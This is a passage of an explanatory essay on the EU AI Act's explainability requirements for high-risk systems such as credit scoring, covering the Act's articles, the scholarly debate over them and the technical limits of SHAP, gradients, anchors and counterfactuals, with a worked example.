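# Unexplainable parts of high-risk AI systems and the explainability requirements of the EU AI Act

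## The AI Act's high-risk rules and what counts as an explanation

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Apart from a short list of bans, its strictest rules for AI systems apply to high-risk systems, which include software for scoring loan applicants and sorting job applications. These systems must be transparent enough for the people who use them to interpret their output. Yet many systems contain parts that nobody, including the engineers who built them, can reliably explain. A system has an explainability gap when the law requires something to be interpretable or explained but available methods cannot reliably explain it.

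### What makes a system high-risk

The Act regulates AI systems according to their use, and most face no requirements. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites an estimate, from the time of the original proposal, that 85% of AI systems would be unregulated.

A system can become high-risk through product safety law or through its use. The first route applies when the system is a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment (an outside check before sale). The second route is Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services.

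Under Annex III, whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its maker intends. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help firms apply that test, and a final version is due by the end of 2026. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, notes that under the draft, having a human review the output does not take a system out of the high-risk class, which firms might easily miss. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having that oversight cannot exempt a system.

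Point 5(b) of Annex III covers AI systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score, with an exception for fraud detection (McCann FitzGerald, *Essential Services Spotlight*). The legislators included these systems because a score determines a person's access to money, housing, electricity and telecommunications, and because scoring systems may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination, for example by ethnic origin or gender, or create new ones (recital 58 of the Act's preamble, in artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*).

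In the examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a system is high-risk if it uses a person's payment behaviour and income to calculate a score that supports a decision on a consumer loan or a mortgage. Point 5(b) does not cover software that only values the house offered as collateral, software that monitors existing loans for the bank's internal risk control, or an assistant that helps an applicant fill in the form. A customer may therefore encounter several AI systems at the same bank, of which only the scoring system has to meet the high-risk requirements.

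Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category, and providers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify. A system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and does one of four limited jobs, such as a narrow procedural task. A tool that translates application letters might qualify, but a credit-scoring system is unlikely to, because credit scores are meant to influence the outcome.

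### Who owes information to whom

The Act assigns duties by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. If a software company sells a scoring system to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a scoring system and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

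The applicant is the affected person. Article 3 does not define that term, but Article 86 makes it fairly clear that it means someone subject to a decision the deployer takes based on the system's output.

A credit agency may run a credit-scoring system and sell the scores to a lender, who then decides whether to lend. The European Commission treats the agency as the deployer in that case, and the system is still high-risk even though the lender makes the decision. This makes it unclear who must explain a refusal to the applicant, because Article 86 is written as if the deployer and the decision-maker were the same firm.

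Information about a high-risk system comes in three layers, each with its own reader:

| Layer | From | To | What it covers for a credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Provider | Authorities and assessors | How the provider designed, built and tested the system |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | Deployer | What the score means, how accurate it is, and in what circumstances it may go wrong |
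| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Deployer | Affected person | What part the score played in this decision, and the decision's main elements |

The technical documentation and the instructions for use describe the system in general, while only the explanation under Article 86 concerns a single decision about a single person. That explanation depends partly on the instructions. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists the system's capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output among the contents of the instructions, "where applicable". A bank that receives nothing useful under that heading will have little to pass on to the applicant, so an explainability gap in the provider's model can lead to a vague letter of refusal.

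The right in the European Commission's *Article 86* is also narrower than the other two layers. It covers only Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure, so someone incorrectly assessed by a high-risk medical device doesn't have this right unless the system also falls under Annex III.

### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

People use these three words almost interchangeably, and the differences matter for what a provider can honestly claim.

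Transparency is the broadest of the three concepts. A system is transparent to the extent that people have the relevant information about it, such as that it is in use, what it is for, and how often it is wrong. Interpretability concerns whether a person can follow how the system gets from input to output. Explainability concerns whether someone, possibly using a separate tool, can give an account of an output that is true and that its reader understands.

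An imaginary bank assesses applicants with a scorecard. Every applicant starts with 500 points, gains 40 for five years in the same job and loses 60 for each missed payment in the past year. The bank refuses anyone below 480. It therefore refuses an applicant with five years in the same job and two missed payments, who scores 500 + 40 − 120 = 420. Anyone can check the sum and see that with one fewer missed payment the applicant would have scored exactly 480 and passed. The scorecard is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can follow its structure, and that structure also explains the decision.

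If the bank replaced the scorecard with a model that adds up the votes of 800 decision trees, a person could read any one tree but could not keep all 800 in mind. Publishing every tree would make the model extremely transparent, but the applicant would still not know why they failed. To tell them, the bank would need a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output that a separate method produces after the model is trained. Such an account can be easy to read and still be wrong about what the model did. Researchers call how accurately an explanation reflects the model its faithfulness, and a reader cannot judge that from the explanation alone.

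The Act does not clearly distinguish interpretability from explainability. Since the 2026 amendment, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* has 70 definitions, two of them new, but it defines neither word. Their legal meaning has to come from the operative articles, which refer to deployers who can "interpret" an output and to information relevant to "explain" it.

### Why a part goes unexplained

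Four different causes can leave a part of a system unexplained, and credit scoring supplies an example of each.

Sometimes no known method can explain part of an AI system. Suppose a bank uses a large neural network to condense two years of account transactions into several hundred numbers, then computes a credit score from them with a formula. The engineers can print out every number, but they have no method for determining reliably and fully what each one represents. They can honestly say little more than that the transaction history lowered the score.

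In other cases a method exists but its results are unreliable. For example, a bank analyst runs SHAP, a method that divides one prediction into a contribution from each input feature, on a refused application. The result shows missed payments as the main cause. When the analyst runs it again with a different sample of customers as the point of comparison, the main cause is a recent change of address. Neither the applicant nor the model has changed, and the bank has no good reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

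In other cases, the information exists but a supplier withholds it. A credit agency may know which data went into a score and how much weight each item had, but give the lender only the final number. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, describes a similar dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case before the EU's Court of Justice. An algorithm rated a woman as financially unreliable when she wanted a phone contract, and the company responsible refused to explain the rating, citing trade secrets among other defences. The Court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles behind the result.

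Finally, an explanation may be clear to experts but not to its intended reader. For example, the bank might send the refused applicant a table of 60 input features, each with its contribution in log-odds (a logarithmic scale for probabilities). A statistician could interpret the table, but the applicant could not use it to find out whether the refusal was based on a debt she paid off last year.

These problems need very different remedies, so a provider needs to know which one it has. A contract or a court order can release withheld information, and clearer writing can fix an unreadable table. Neither remedy would help with the neural network that condenses transactions, where the provider would have to choose between a simpler model and safeguards around the part that can't be explained. With the unstable SHAP result, the provider would first have to test how far the instability goes. A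 firm misdescribes its own system if it records a part as "technically unexplainable" when its supplier has merely declined to answer. A system can also have several of these problems at once, and a claim that no method exists can go out of date.

### Which rules apply when

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, on 27 July, an amending law entered into force: Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the text in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from two later dates:

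- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I

Those three sections contain the classification rules, the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and the duties of providers and deployers. The legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all running late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the rules to apply only after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. Those dates could arrive before the standards are ready. By October 2026, one harmonised standard, on quality management, had been published and the rest were still under development, according to the European Parliament's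 *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 13 and 86. It is relevant to withheld information, however, because it adds fines for breaches of Article 25(2) and (4). Article 25(4) requires providers and their component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Article 25 is among the postponed rules, so these fines are postponed too.

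Some duties already apply to a bank that scores customers with AI, but none of them requires the scoring model to be interpretable. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* dates the bans and the AI literacy rules to 2 February 2025. Since the amendment, the literacy rule requires providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee any particular level of it. The disclosure rules in Article 50, such as the duty to tell chatbot users that they are dealing with a machine, have applied since 2 August 2026.

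The amended Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market or in service before the new start date from the Act's high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. Recital 39 of the amendment extends this to later copies of the same type and model. (The European Commission's answer still lists the old cut-off of 2 August 2026.) Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank has no such deadline, and could in principle start running a scoring model in November 2027 and keep using it for many years without having to close or document an explainability gap under the Act. That depends largely on whether retraining the model on fresh data counts as a significant change in design, and recital 39 includes no test for that.

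It is harder to determine when Article 86 starts to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the postponement as limited to Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the date Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave before the amendment. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes a system high-risk, does not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. This suggests that the right does not yet cover credit scoring, and Article 111(2) supports the same conclusion for systems already in service. An applicant who demanded an Article 86 explanation today could argue for one but would probably lose. The stronger basis for now is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law,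 under which the Court decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

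## How much explainability the Act requires

The Act sets no score, threshold or test for explainability. Its requirements for high-risk systems don't mention explainable AI (XAI), the research field that develops methods for explaining models. How explainable a provider must make a system depends on a few phrases in Articles 8, 13 and 14, which lawyers and computer scientists read differently.

### "Sufficiently transparent" for what?

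Article 13(1), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design and develop a high-risk system so that it is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to "interpret" its output and use it appropriately. Because the duty applies to design, a provider can't meet it by writing a good manual for a system that nobody could interpret. The duty also concerns the output, so a bank that buys a scoring system doesn't have to be able to trace each score through 800 decision trees. The output must be interpretable to the deployer, here the bank. The applicant has a separate right under Article 86.

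"Sufficiently" has no fixed level, because it depends on what the deployer has to do with the output. The next sentence of Article 13(1) requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency" so that provider and deployer can both meet their obligations under Section 3 of the same chapter. Deployers must, among other things, follow the instructions for use, assign human oversight to competent people and monitor how the system operates. A workable test is therefore whether the bank's staff know enough to do these jobs. A credit officer who can't tell when a score is unreliable can't monitor the system properly, even with extensive documentation.

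The difficult word in Article 13(1) is "interpret". Someone who hears there is a 70% chance of rain can interpret the forecast (it rains on about seven in ten such days) and decide whether to take an umbrella, without knowing anything about the weather model. Similarly, a credit officer may know that a score of 420 means a one-in-eight chance of default within a year, and that the estimate is poor for people who have recently moved to the country, but not know why this applicant scored 420. Article 13(1) clearly requires that the officer be able to find out what the score means. Most of the disagreement is about whether the officer must also be able to find out why the applicant got it.

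*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, makes much the same distinction. Interpretability in the broader sense means understanding how a system generally works, and in the narrow sense it means understanding why the system produced a certain output.

Recitals set out the aims of a law, and courts use them to interpret its articles, but they can't create duties that the articles don't contain. Under recital 72 of the Act, deployers should be able to understand how the system works, evaluate how it functions, and grasp its strengths and limitations. This requires more than knowing how to read a score, but it all concerns the system as a whole. The recital's closest reference to individual outputs is its mention of human oversight measures that help deployers interpret them. It therefore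 supports a duty to explain how a system works in general, but only weakly supports a duty to give reasons in each case.

### What "where applicable" excuses

Article 13(3) lists what the instructions for use must at least contain. Two items concern explanation, and both begin with "where applicable". Point (b)(iv) covers the system's technical capabilities and characteristics "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output". Point (b)(vii) covers information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

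The provider of the neural network that condenses account transactions into unreadable numbers might argue that point (iv) doesn't apply because the system has no capability to explain its output, so the instructions don't need to cover it. This is a sound reading of point (iv) alone, which requires a provider to describe a capability but not to build one. The expression "where applicable" also suggests that the legislators expected some lawful high-risk systems to have no such capability, since it would otherwise be redundant.

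The provider can't extend the argument to Article 13(1), though. That paragraph governs the design of the system rather than the contents of a manual, and it has no qualifier. A qualifier on one item in the manual's list of contents can't lower a duty in a different paragraph. Point (vii) repeats the language of Article 13(1) almost word for word, so if "where applicable" excused providers of opaque systems from point (vii), they would have to make the output interpretable but could withhold the information needed to interpret it. It is more sensible to read point (vii) as inapplicable when nobody needs information to interpret the output, as with a safety component that stops a lift when it detects a fault.

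Two neighbouring provisions also limit what a provider can leave out. Article 13(2) requires information that is "concise, complete, correct and clear", and instructions that never mention the lack of reasons for individual scores are arguably incomplete. Article 13(3)(d) requires a description of the human oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. This requirement has no qualifier, while others in the list apply only "when appropriate" (performance on particular groups) or "where relevant" (logs). But point (d) only covers measures the provider has "put in place". A provider with none would have little to describe, and would have to justify their absence under Article 14.

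A provider may therefore have nothing to report under point (iv) and still breach Article 13(1), depending on what the deployer needs. A bank might have two tools, neither of which gives reasons. One estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and the provider has published its error rates for different groups of applicants. A credit officer can weigh that estimate against the applicant's payslips and reach a decision. The other tool marks some applications as "inconsistent" without indicating what they are inconsistent with. The officer can only follow the mark or ignore it, which isn't appropriate use. The second tool would fail Article 13(1) even if no known method could explain its marks.

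Adding an explanation method to a system doesn't guarantee compliance either. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a doctor, a deployer under the Act, who uses a model that predicts heart disease. The explanation method SHAP shows that age lowers the prediction for a 43-year-old patient and makes no difference for a 53-year-old. The doctor naturally concludes that the younger patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53. In a complex model it could be lower, because the contributions of other features may also change with age.

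*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reads Article 13(1) more strictly, claiming that providers who rely on SHAP rankings from a single model fail it whenever input features are correlated, because retraining the model from a different random starting point can change which feature ranks as most important. This overstates the requirement. Article 13(1) is about the system's output, so an unstable ranking doesn't put a provider in breach if the provider makes the credit score interpretable by other means. But if the provider presents that ranking to the bank as the reason for the score, the information is hardly "correct" under Article 13(2).

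### Available tools and the state of the art

Article 14 requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a way that lets the people assigned to it oversee it effectively. Under Article 14(4)(c), those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available.

"Available" could mean the tools supplied with the system or any tools that exist. Under the first meaning, a provider who supplies none has little to take into account. Under the second, a provider has to know the field and consider whether any existing tool would help. The purpose of Article 14 supports the wider meaning, because otherwise a provider could reduce its duty by supplying fewer tools. But a provider can take a tool into account without adopting it. The overseer must be able to interpret the output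 *correctly*, so a provider may have good grounds for rejecting a method that produces plausible but wrong accounts of the model.

Under Article 8(1), high-risk systems must comply with all of these requirements, taking into account their intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art in AI. The provision adds no requirement of its own. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 8 to 15 into 111 candidate requirements and reduces them to 87. It discards all four candidates from Article 8 because that article only requires systems to meet the requirements in the articles that follow.

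Article 8(1) can still greatly affect how much explanation a provider must give. Because it refers to the system's intended purpose, the same model might be transparent enough for one use but not for another. A bank could use an unexplained score to select applications for a second, full review by a person who does not rely on the score. The bank would need to know much more about the same score to refuse applicants based on it.

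A provider isn't behind the state of the art merely because it can't explain the inside of a large neural network, since researchers can't yet do so either. "Generally acknowledged" also suggests that a promising new laboratory technique doesn't count. But the state of the art includes simpler models as well as explanation tools. Schnurr notes that specialised interpretable models can be relatively accurate on tabular data, the kind of data in most loan applications, but struggle to match complex models on text and video. A provider that chose an opaque model for a table of incomes and missed payments would therefore find it harder to argue that the gap in explainability was unavoidable.

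Article 8(1) requires providers to comply while taking the state of the art into account, not only as far as the state of the art allows, so it doesn't reduce Article 13(1) to a duty to do one's best. The Act states such limits explicitly elsewhere. Article 10(3) requires training data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible", and Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, but Article 13(1) has no similar wording. If a deployer can't interpret the output well enough for the intended purpose, and no method can help, the natural conclusion is that the provider must change the model or narrow the purpose. Nannini (2024), in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, reports that Selbst and Powles reached a similar view of EU data protection law in 2017, namely that a system that can't meet the law's requirements can't lawfully be used.

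### Is there an implied duty to use explanation methods?

The best-known case against such a duty comes from the Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre. *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) argued that the Act neither requires explainable-AI methods nor bans black-box systems, meaning systems whose inner workings people can't follow, and that it pursued its aims through transparency, including documentation, and human oversight. The paper also noted that explanation methods are still being intensively researched and have technical limitations.

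Their worked example was software that monitors students during exams. According to Nannini, it showed that documentation, instructions for use and organisational measures could meet the requirements without an explanation method or an interpretable model. The analysis concerned the 2021 proposal, so it doesn't automatically apply to the law as adopted.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) also dealt with the draft. It called it a "persistent myth" that EU law requires all AI decisions to be explainable, and urged the legislators to clarify whether explainability was an obligation in its own right or just a part of transparency, which they never did.

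Schnurr analysed the final text and, much like the Joint Research Centre, concluded that information about a system's characteristics, limitations and risks is generally enough. Interpretable models or post-hoc explanations become necessary only where a particular use carries risks that nothing else can mitigate. Schnurr's reasons are practical: interpretable models are usually less accurate, post-hoc explanations can misrepresent the model, and a threshold is hard to set because there is no agreed way to measure interpretability. It may sometimes be more useful to communicate uncertainty, for example by telling the credit officer that a score is 420 give or take 60.

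Amazon, Microsoft and the Belgian and Greek telecoms regulators were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input, and the conclusion suits companies that sell complex models. Whoever backed the project, the reasoning has a weak point. Schnurr suggests that general information about a system can help people infer why it produced a specific output. That is true of a scorecard with a few published rules, but for the network that condenses transactions, an error rate and a description of the training data reveal almost nothing about why the bank refused a particular applicant. Schnurr's position holds only if interpreting an output means knowing what it signifies and how far to trust it.

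By contrast, *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) interpreted the original proposal as requiring a system to be explainable enough for its provider, and later the authorities that monitor it, to evaluate whether it complies with the law. But assessors can evaluate a good deal without explanations. For example, they can run a credit model on past cases to measure how often it is wrong, and for whom. Explanations matter more when the tests reveal a problem and someone has to find the cause, such as a postcode serving as a proxy for ethnic origin.

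Nannini goes further, describing high-risk systems under the final Act as "legally required to ensure embedded explainability capacities by design". This reading combines Articles 13 and 14 with the right to an explanation in Article 86. But Nannini also finds that the Act doesn't define what counts as sufficient or provide metrics for judging an explanation, and warns that providers could exploit this by offering token explanations. Nannini also cites the exam-monitoring example without disputing it. If that system can comply without any explanation method, the Act can't contain a general mandate to use such methods. The remaining requirement is that people can understand the outputs, which the Joint Research Centre's researchers would probably accept.

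Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, write that the EU's new rules implicitly require explainable AI. They rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and stability, then weighted the ratings by how strongly they think each article of the Act requires each property. The result is a "compliance score" between 0 and 1. The scores may help a provider choose between methods, but the researchers warn that they don't prove legal compliance. The scores also can't prove that the Act requires explainable AI, because the researchers already assumed this when they set the weights.

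*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) accepts that the AI Act sets no tangible thresholds for transparency. It still predicts that two other laws, the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Liability Directive, will make explainability a de facto requirement for all AI models deployed in the EU. The AI Liability Directive was only a proposal, however, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. Data protection law does give some people a right to an explanation, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but that is a separate duty with its own conditions and doesn't change what Article 13 requires of a provider.

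Some researchers focus on questions outside this dispute. Fresz and colleagues (2024), in *How should AI decisions be explained?*, examine other areas of European law, which they consider underexplored compared with the AI Act. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, interviewed eight experts because the Act requires that people be able to interpret outputs but gives no technical guidance on how to achieve this.

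### How the wording changed after 2021

Much of this literature discusses the Commission's proposal of April 2021, and the relevant provisions changed before the Act became law:

| Provision | Proposal of 2021 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Article 8 | Compliance takes account of intended purpose and risk management | Adds the generally acknowledged state of the art |
| Article 13(1) | "Users" can interpret the output | "Deployers" can interpret the output |
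| Article 13(3)(b) | No item on explaining or interpreting the output | Adds points (iv) and (vii), both "where applicable" |
| Article 14(4)(c) | Refers "in particular" to the system's characteristics and the available interpretation tools | Mentions the available tools only as an example |

Replacing "users" with "deployers" changed little, since the proposal defined a user in nearly the same way as the Act defines a deployer. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) still quotes Article 13(1) with the old word "users", more than a year after the Act was adopted.

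The two new points in Article 13(3)(b) matter more because they add explanation to the list of required information. The final Act therefore covers the subject more fully than the text that the Joint Research Centre's researchers analysed in 2023. But the legislators qualified both points, and neither obliges a provider to use an explanation method, so the researchers' central finding still holds.

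In its negotiating position of June 2023, the European Parliament proposed a definition of transparency in Article 13(1) that would have required providers to use all available technical means, in line with the state of the art, to make the output interpretable. This would have come very close to a general duty to use explanation methods wherever they worked. The final Article 13(1) does not include this requirement. Anyone who reads the same duty into the final text therefore has to explain why the legislators left it out, though courts give drafting history less weight than a law's wording and purpose, and negotiators drop phrases for many reasons.

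On balance, the better reading is the Joint Research Centre's, that the Act contains no general duty to use explanation methods. A duty to provide reasons can still arise for a particular system if a deployer couldn't use its output appropriately without them.

### What standards, guidelines and courts have to decide

The Act lets a provider choose its own method and doesn't make a black-box model unlawful in itself, but an opaque high-risk system must still comply with Article 13(1). The Act doesn't specify how to show that a deployer can interpret an output.

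Harmonised standards could supply that part, since a system that follows one is presumed to conform. Schnurr recommends separate standards or guidelines for each area of risk, which would identify the uses that call for an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation. A rule that only prescribed interpretable models could fail to help people understand a system. Schnurr cites research suggesting that people are worse at predicting the output of some interpretable models than that of black-box models. A standard for credit scoring might do better to test the credit officers, for instance by checking whether they notice when a score is wrong.

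The Commission can also publish guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which would influence national authorities but wouldn't bind a court. Only the Court of Justice can finally decide whether "interpret" in Article 13(1) includes the reasons for a single output, and whether a provider may rely on an explainability gap that it created by choosing an opaque model when a simpler one was adequate. The first disputes about credit scoring under Article 13 can't arise before December 2027, and a reference to the Court usually takes more than a year. Providers will therefore have to choose a reading and design their systems around it well before the Court can rule.

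## Why common explanation methods fail on complex models

A provider that wants to explain individual credit scores usually uses post-hoc explanation tools because they are free and run on almost any model. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, notes that finance firms widely use two of these tools, SHAP and LIME. It also notes that models combining many decision trees beat neural networks on typical credit data, though their lead over logistic regression, a much simpler technique, is moderate. Whether the tools work on such models therefore matters a great deal for credit scoring.

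### Gradients, counterfactuals, anchors and SHAP

These explanations are local, meaning each concerns one output for one person. The model is f, the applicant's data is x (a list of d features such as income and age), and the score is f(x).

A **gradient explanation** gives, for each feature, the rate at which the score changes when that feature alone changes by a tiny amount. These rates are the partial derivatives (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_d). If the entry for monthly income is 0.02, one more euro of income raises the score by about 0.02 points. LIME, a closely related method, generates thousands of made-up variations on the applicant and runs the model on them. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to variations near the applicant, and uses the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

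A **counterfactual explanation** is a changed version of the input that would have received a different decision. Any such version is a weak counterfactual, and the x′ with the smallest distance ‖x′ − x‖ from the original input x is a strong one. Practical tools search by trial and error and can't guarantee that they have found the closest version, so they produce weak counterfactuals.

An **anchor** is a rule that the applicant satisfies, such as "income under €1,500 and at least two missed payments", and for which most people who satisfy it get the same decision. Its coverage is the share of all people who satisfy the rule. Its precision is the share of those people who get the same decision as the applicant. A perfect anchor has a precision of 100%.

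**SHAP** uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game among its players. For any set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the other features take values from other people. Then:

contribution of feature j = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the average output when feature j also takes the applicant's value. The first bracket weights that change so that the sum is an average over every order of fixing the features. All the contributions add up to the applicant's score minus the average score.

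With 20 features, there are 524,288 sets S for each feature. Shortcuts exist for decision trees, but for most other models the tools must estimate the result from samples.

### A SHAP calculation, step by step

Suppose the tool that marks some credit applications as "inconsistent" uses two features. Feature 1 is 1 if the applicant claims to have a job, and feature 2 is 1 if a salary arrives in the applicant's account. The model outputs 1 (a mark) when the two differ and 0 when they match. To keep the calculations short, assume that each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and that the two are independent, although real features would not be independent.

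The first applicant claims a job but receives no salary. The input is (1,0) and the output is 1. SHAP needs four averages:

- With nothing fixed, the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) give 0, 1, 1 and 0, so v(∅) = 0.5.
- With feature 1 fixed at 1, the inputs (1,0) and (1,1) give 1 and 0, so v({1}) = 0.5.
- With feature 2 fixed at 0, the inputs (0,0) and (1,0) give 0 and 1, so v({2}) = 0.5.
- With both fixed, only (1,0) is left, so v({1,2}) = 1.

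With two features the weights are 0! × 1! / 2! and 1! × 0! / 2!, which are both ½. The contributions are therefore:

Feature 1: ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = +0.25

Feature 2: ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = +0.25

They add up to 0.5, which is the output of 1 minus the average of 0.5, as they should.

The second applicant claims a job and does receive a salary. The input is (1,1) and the output is 0. The averages v(∅) and v({1}) are still 0.5. With feature 2 fixed at 1, the inputs (0,1) and (1,1) give 1 and 0, so v({2}) is 0.5 as well. With both fixed, v({1,2}) = 0. This gives:

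Feature 1: ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25

Feature 2: ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25

Both applicants claim a job, which counts towards a mark for one and against it for the other. Both calculations are correct, but a credit officer who reads "claims a job: +0.25" could easily conclude that claiming a job makes a mark more likely, which is false for anyone with a salary. The numbers are also poor predictors of how the output would change if the features did. If the first applicant stopped claiming a job, the output would fall by 1, four times the stated contribution, but it wouldn't fall at all if both features changed.

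The same two numbers are enough to reconstruct the entire model, but only for a reader who knows the set-up, including that the model has just four possible inputs and always outputs 0 or 1. The first applicant's contributions add up to 0.5, so the average output is 0.5 and exactly two of the four inputs get a mark. Because the contributions are equal, (0,0) and (1,1) must have the same output. They can't both get a mark, because (1,0) already has one and that would make three, so the other marked input must be (0,1).

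### What an explanation adds to the prediction

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, built a theory for tabular data around this dependence on what the reader already knows. They first posted the paper in August 2025, then revised and retitled it in November 2026. In their account a reader narrows down the possible models in stages:

1. The reader starts with a class of functions that the model could be, for instance "some decision tree".
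2. The reader learns the applicant's score. Only the functions that give this applicant this score remain, a set called F_predict.
3. The reader receives the explanation. Only the functions that also have this explanation for this applicant remain, a set called F_explain.

Whether the explanation is informative depends on the patterns of scores that the functions in each set can produce on a random sample of other applicants. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples, there is some chance that F_explain can't produce every pattern that F_predict can. It is uninformative if the two sets can produce the same patterns on practically every sample, however large. The explanation then adds nothing to what the applicant's score alone reveals about how the model treats anyone in the sample.

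A smaller F_explain is not enough. A decision tree's score jumps at its cut-off values and is flat in between, so its gradient is zero for practically every applicant. If an applicant earns €2,417, a gradient of zero rules out trees with a cut-off at exactly €2,417. But moving the cut-off by a cent produces a tree that fits the explanation and almost certainly treats everyone in the sample the same way as before.

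The test is easy to pass, since an explanation that restricts the model's behaviour in a tiny region around the applicant is already informative. Günther and colleagues call it a necessary condition for a useful explanation, and by no means a sufficient one. The usual methods still fail it on rich classes of models:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows that |
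|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on the gradient | Both the gradient and the curvature have a limit |
| SHAP | Any decision tree, or any sum of one-feature trees | The model is a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Any decision tree | The model is a tree of limited depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Any decision tree, continuous function or differentiable function | The model is a tree of limited depth, or its score changes at a limited rate and the explanation includes the counterfactual's score |

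Perfect anchors are informative for trees of any depth, and strong counterfactuals are informative for every class in the last row. Both guarantee that the decision stays the same throughout a region. Practical counterfactual tools can't guarantee this.

The negative proofs all change the model somewhere that neither the explanation nor the sample covers. For a gradient, one can change the function in a tiny region around the applicant, giving it any slope there, without affecting anyone in the sample. A limit on curvature prevents this by forcing the slope to change gradually, so that what holds for the applicant must roughly hold for close neighbours. A limit on the gradient doesn't, because the slope can still change from one permitted value to another over a tiny distance.

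The result for SHAP is more surprising because SHAP uses outputs from across the whole dataset. But an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If features are continuous, almost nobody in a sample shares the applicant's exact income or account balance. A deep enough tree can therefore put each sampled person in a tiny region of their own and give them any score without changing the applicant's SHAP values.

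Limiting the tree's depth removes this freedom. A tree with at most three yes-or-no questions per person has at most eight endpoints, or leaves. The applicant occupies one, so the tree can assign any scores to seven other people. A weak counterfactual occupies another, which leaves room for only six others, so seven people are enough to show a difference.

An explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model and still give its reader no basis for judging any other case. In a model that adds up a separate term for each feature, SHAP recovers each term exactly (relative to its average). Yet if the term for income is a deep tree, a reader who knows the correct contribution of an income of €2,417 cannot infer the contribution of an income of €2,418.

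### Real models are never arbitrarily complex

One could reasonably doubt that a theorem about infinitely deep trees has much to do with actual credit scoring, since no bank uses such a tree. Engineers often limit the depth to about six questions, and they test the model on customers it has not seen, which tends to remove scores that jump wildly from one euro to the next.

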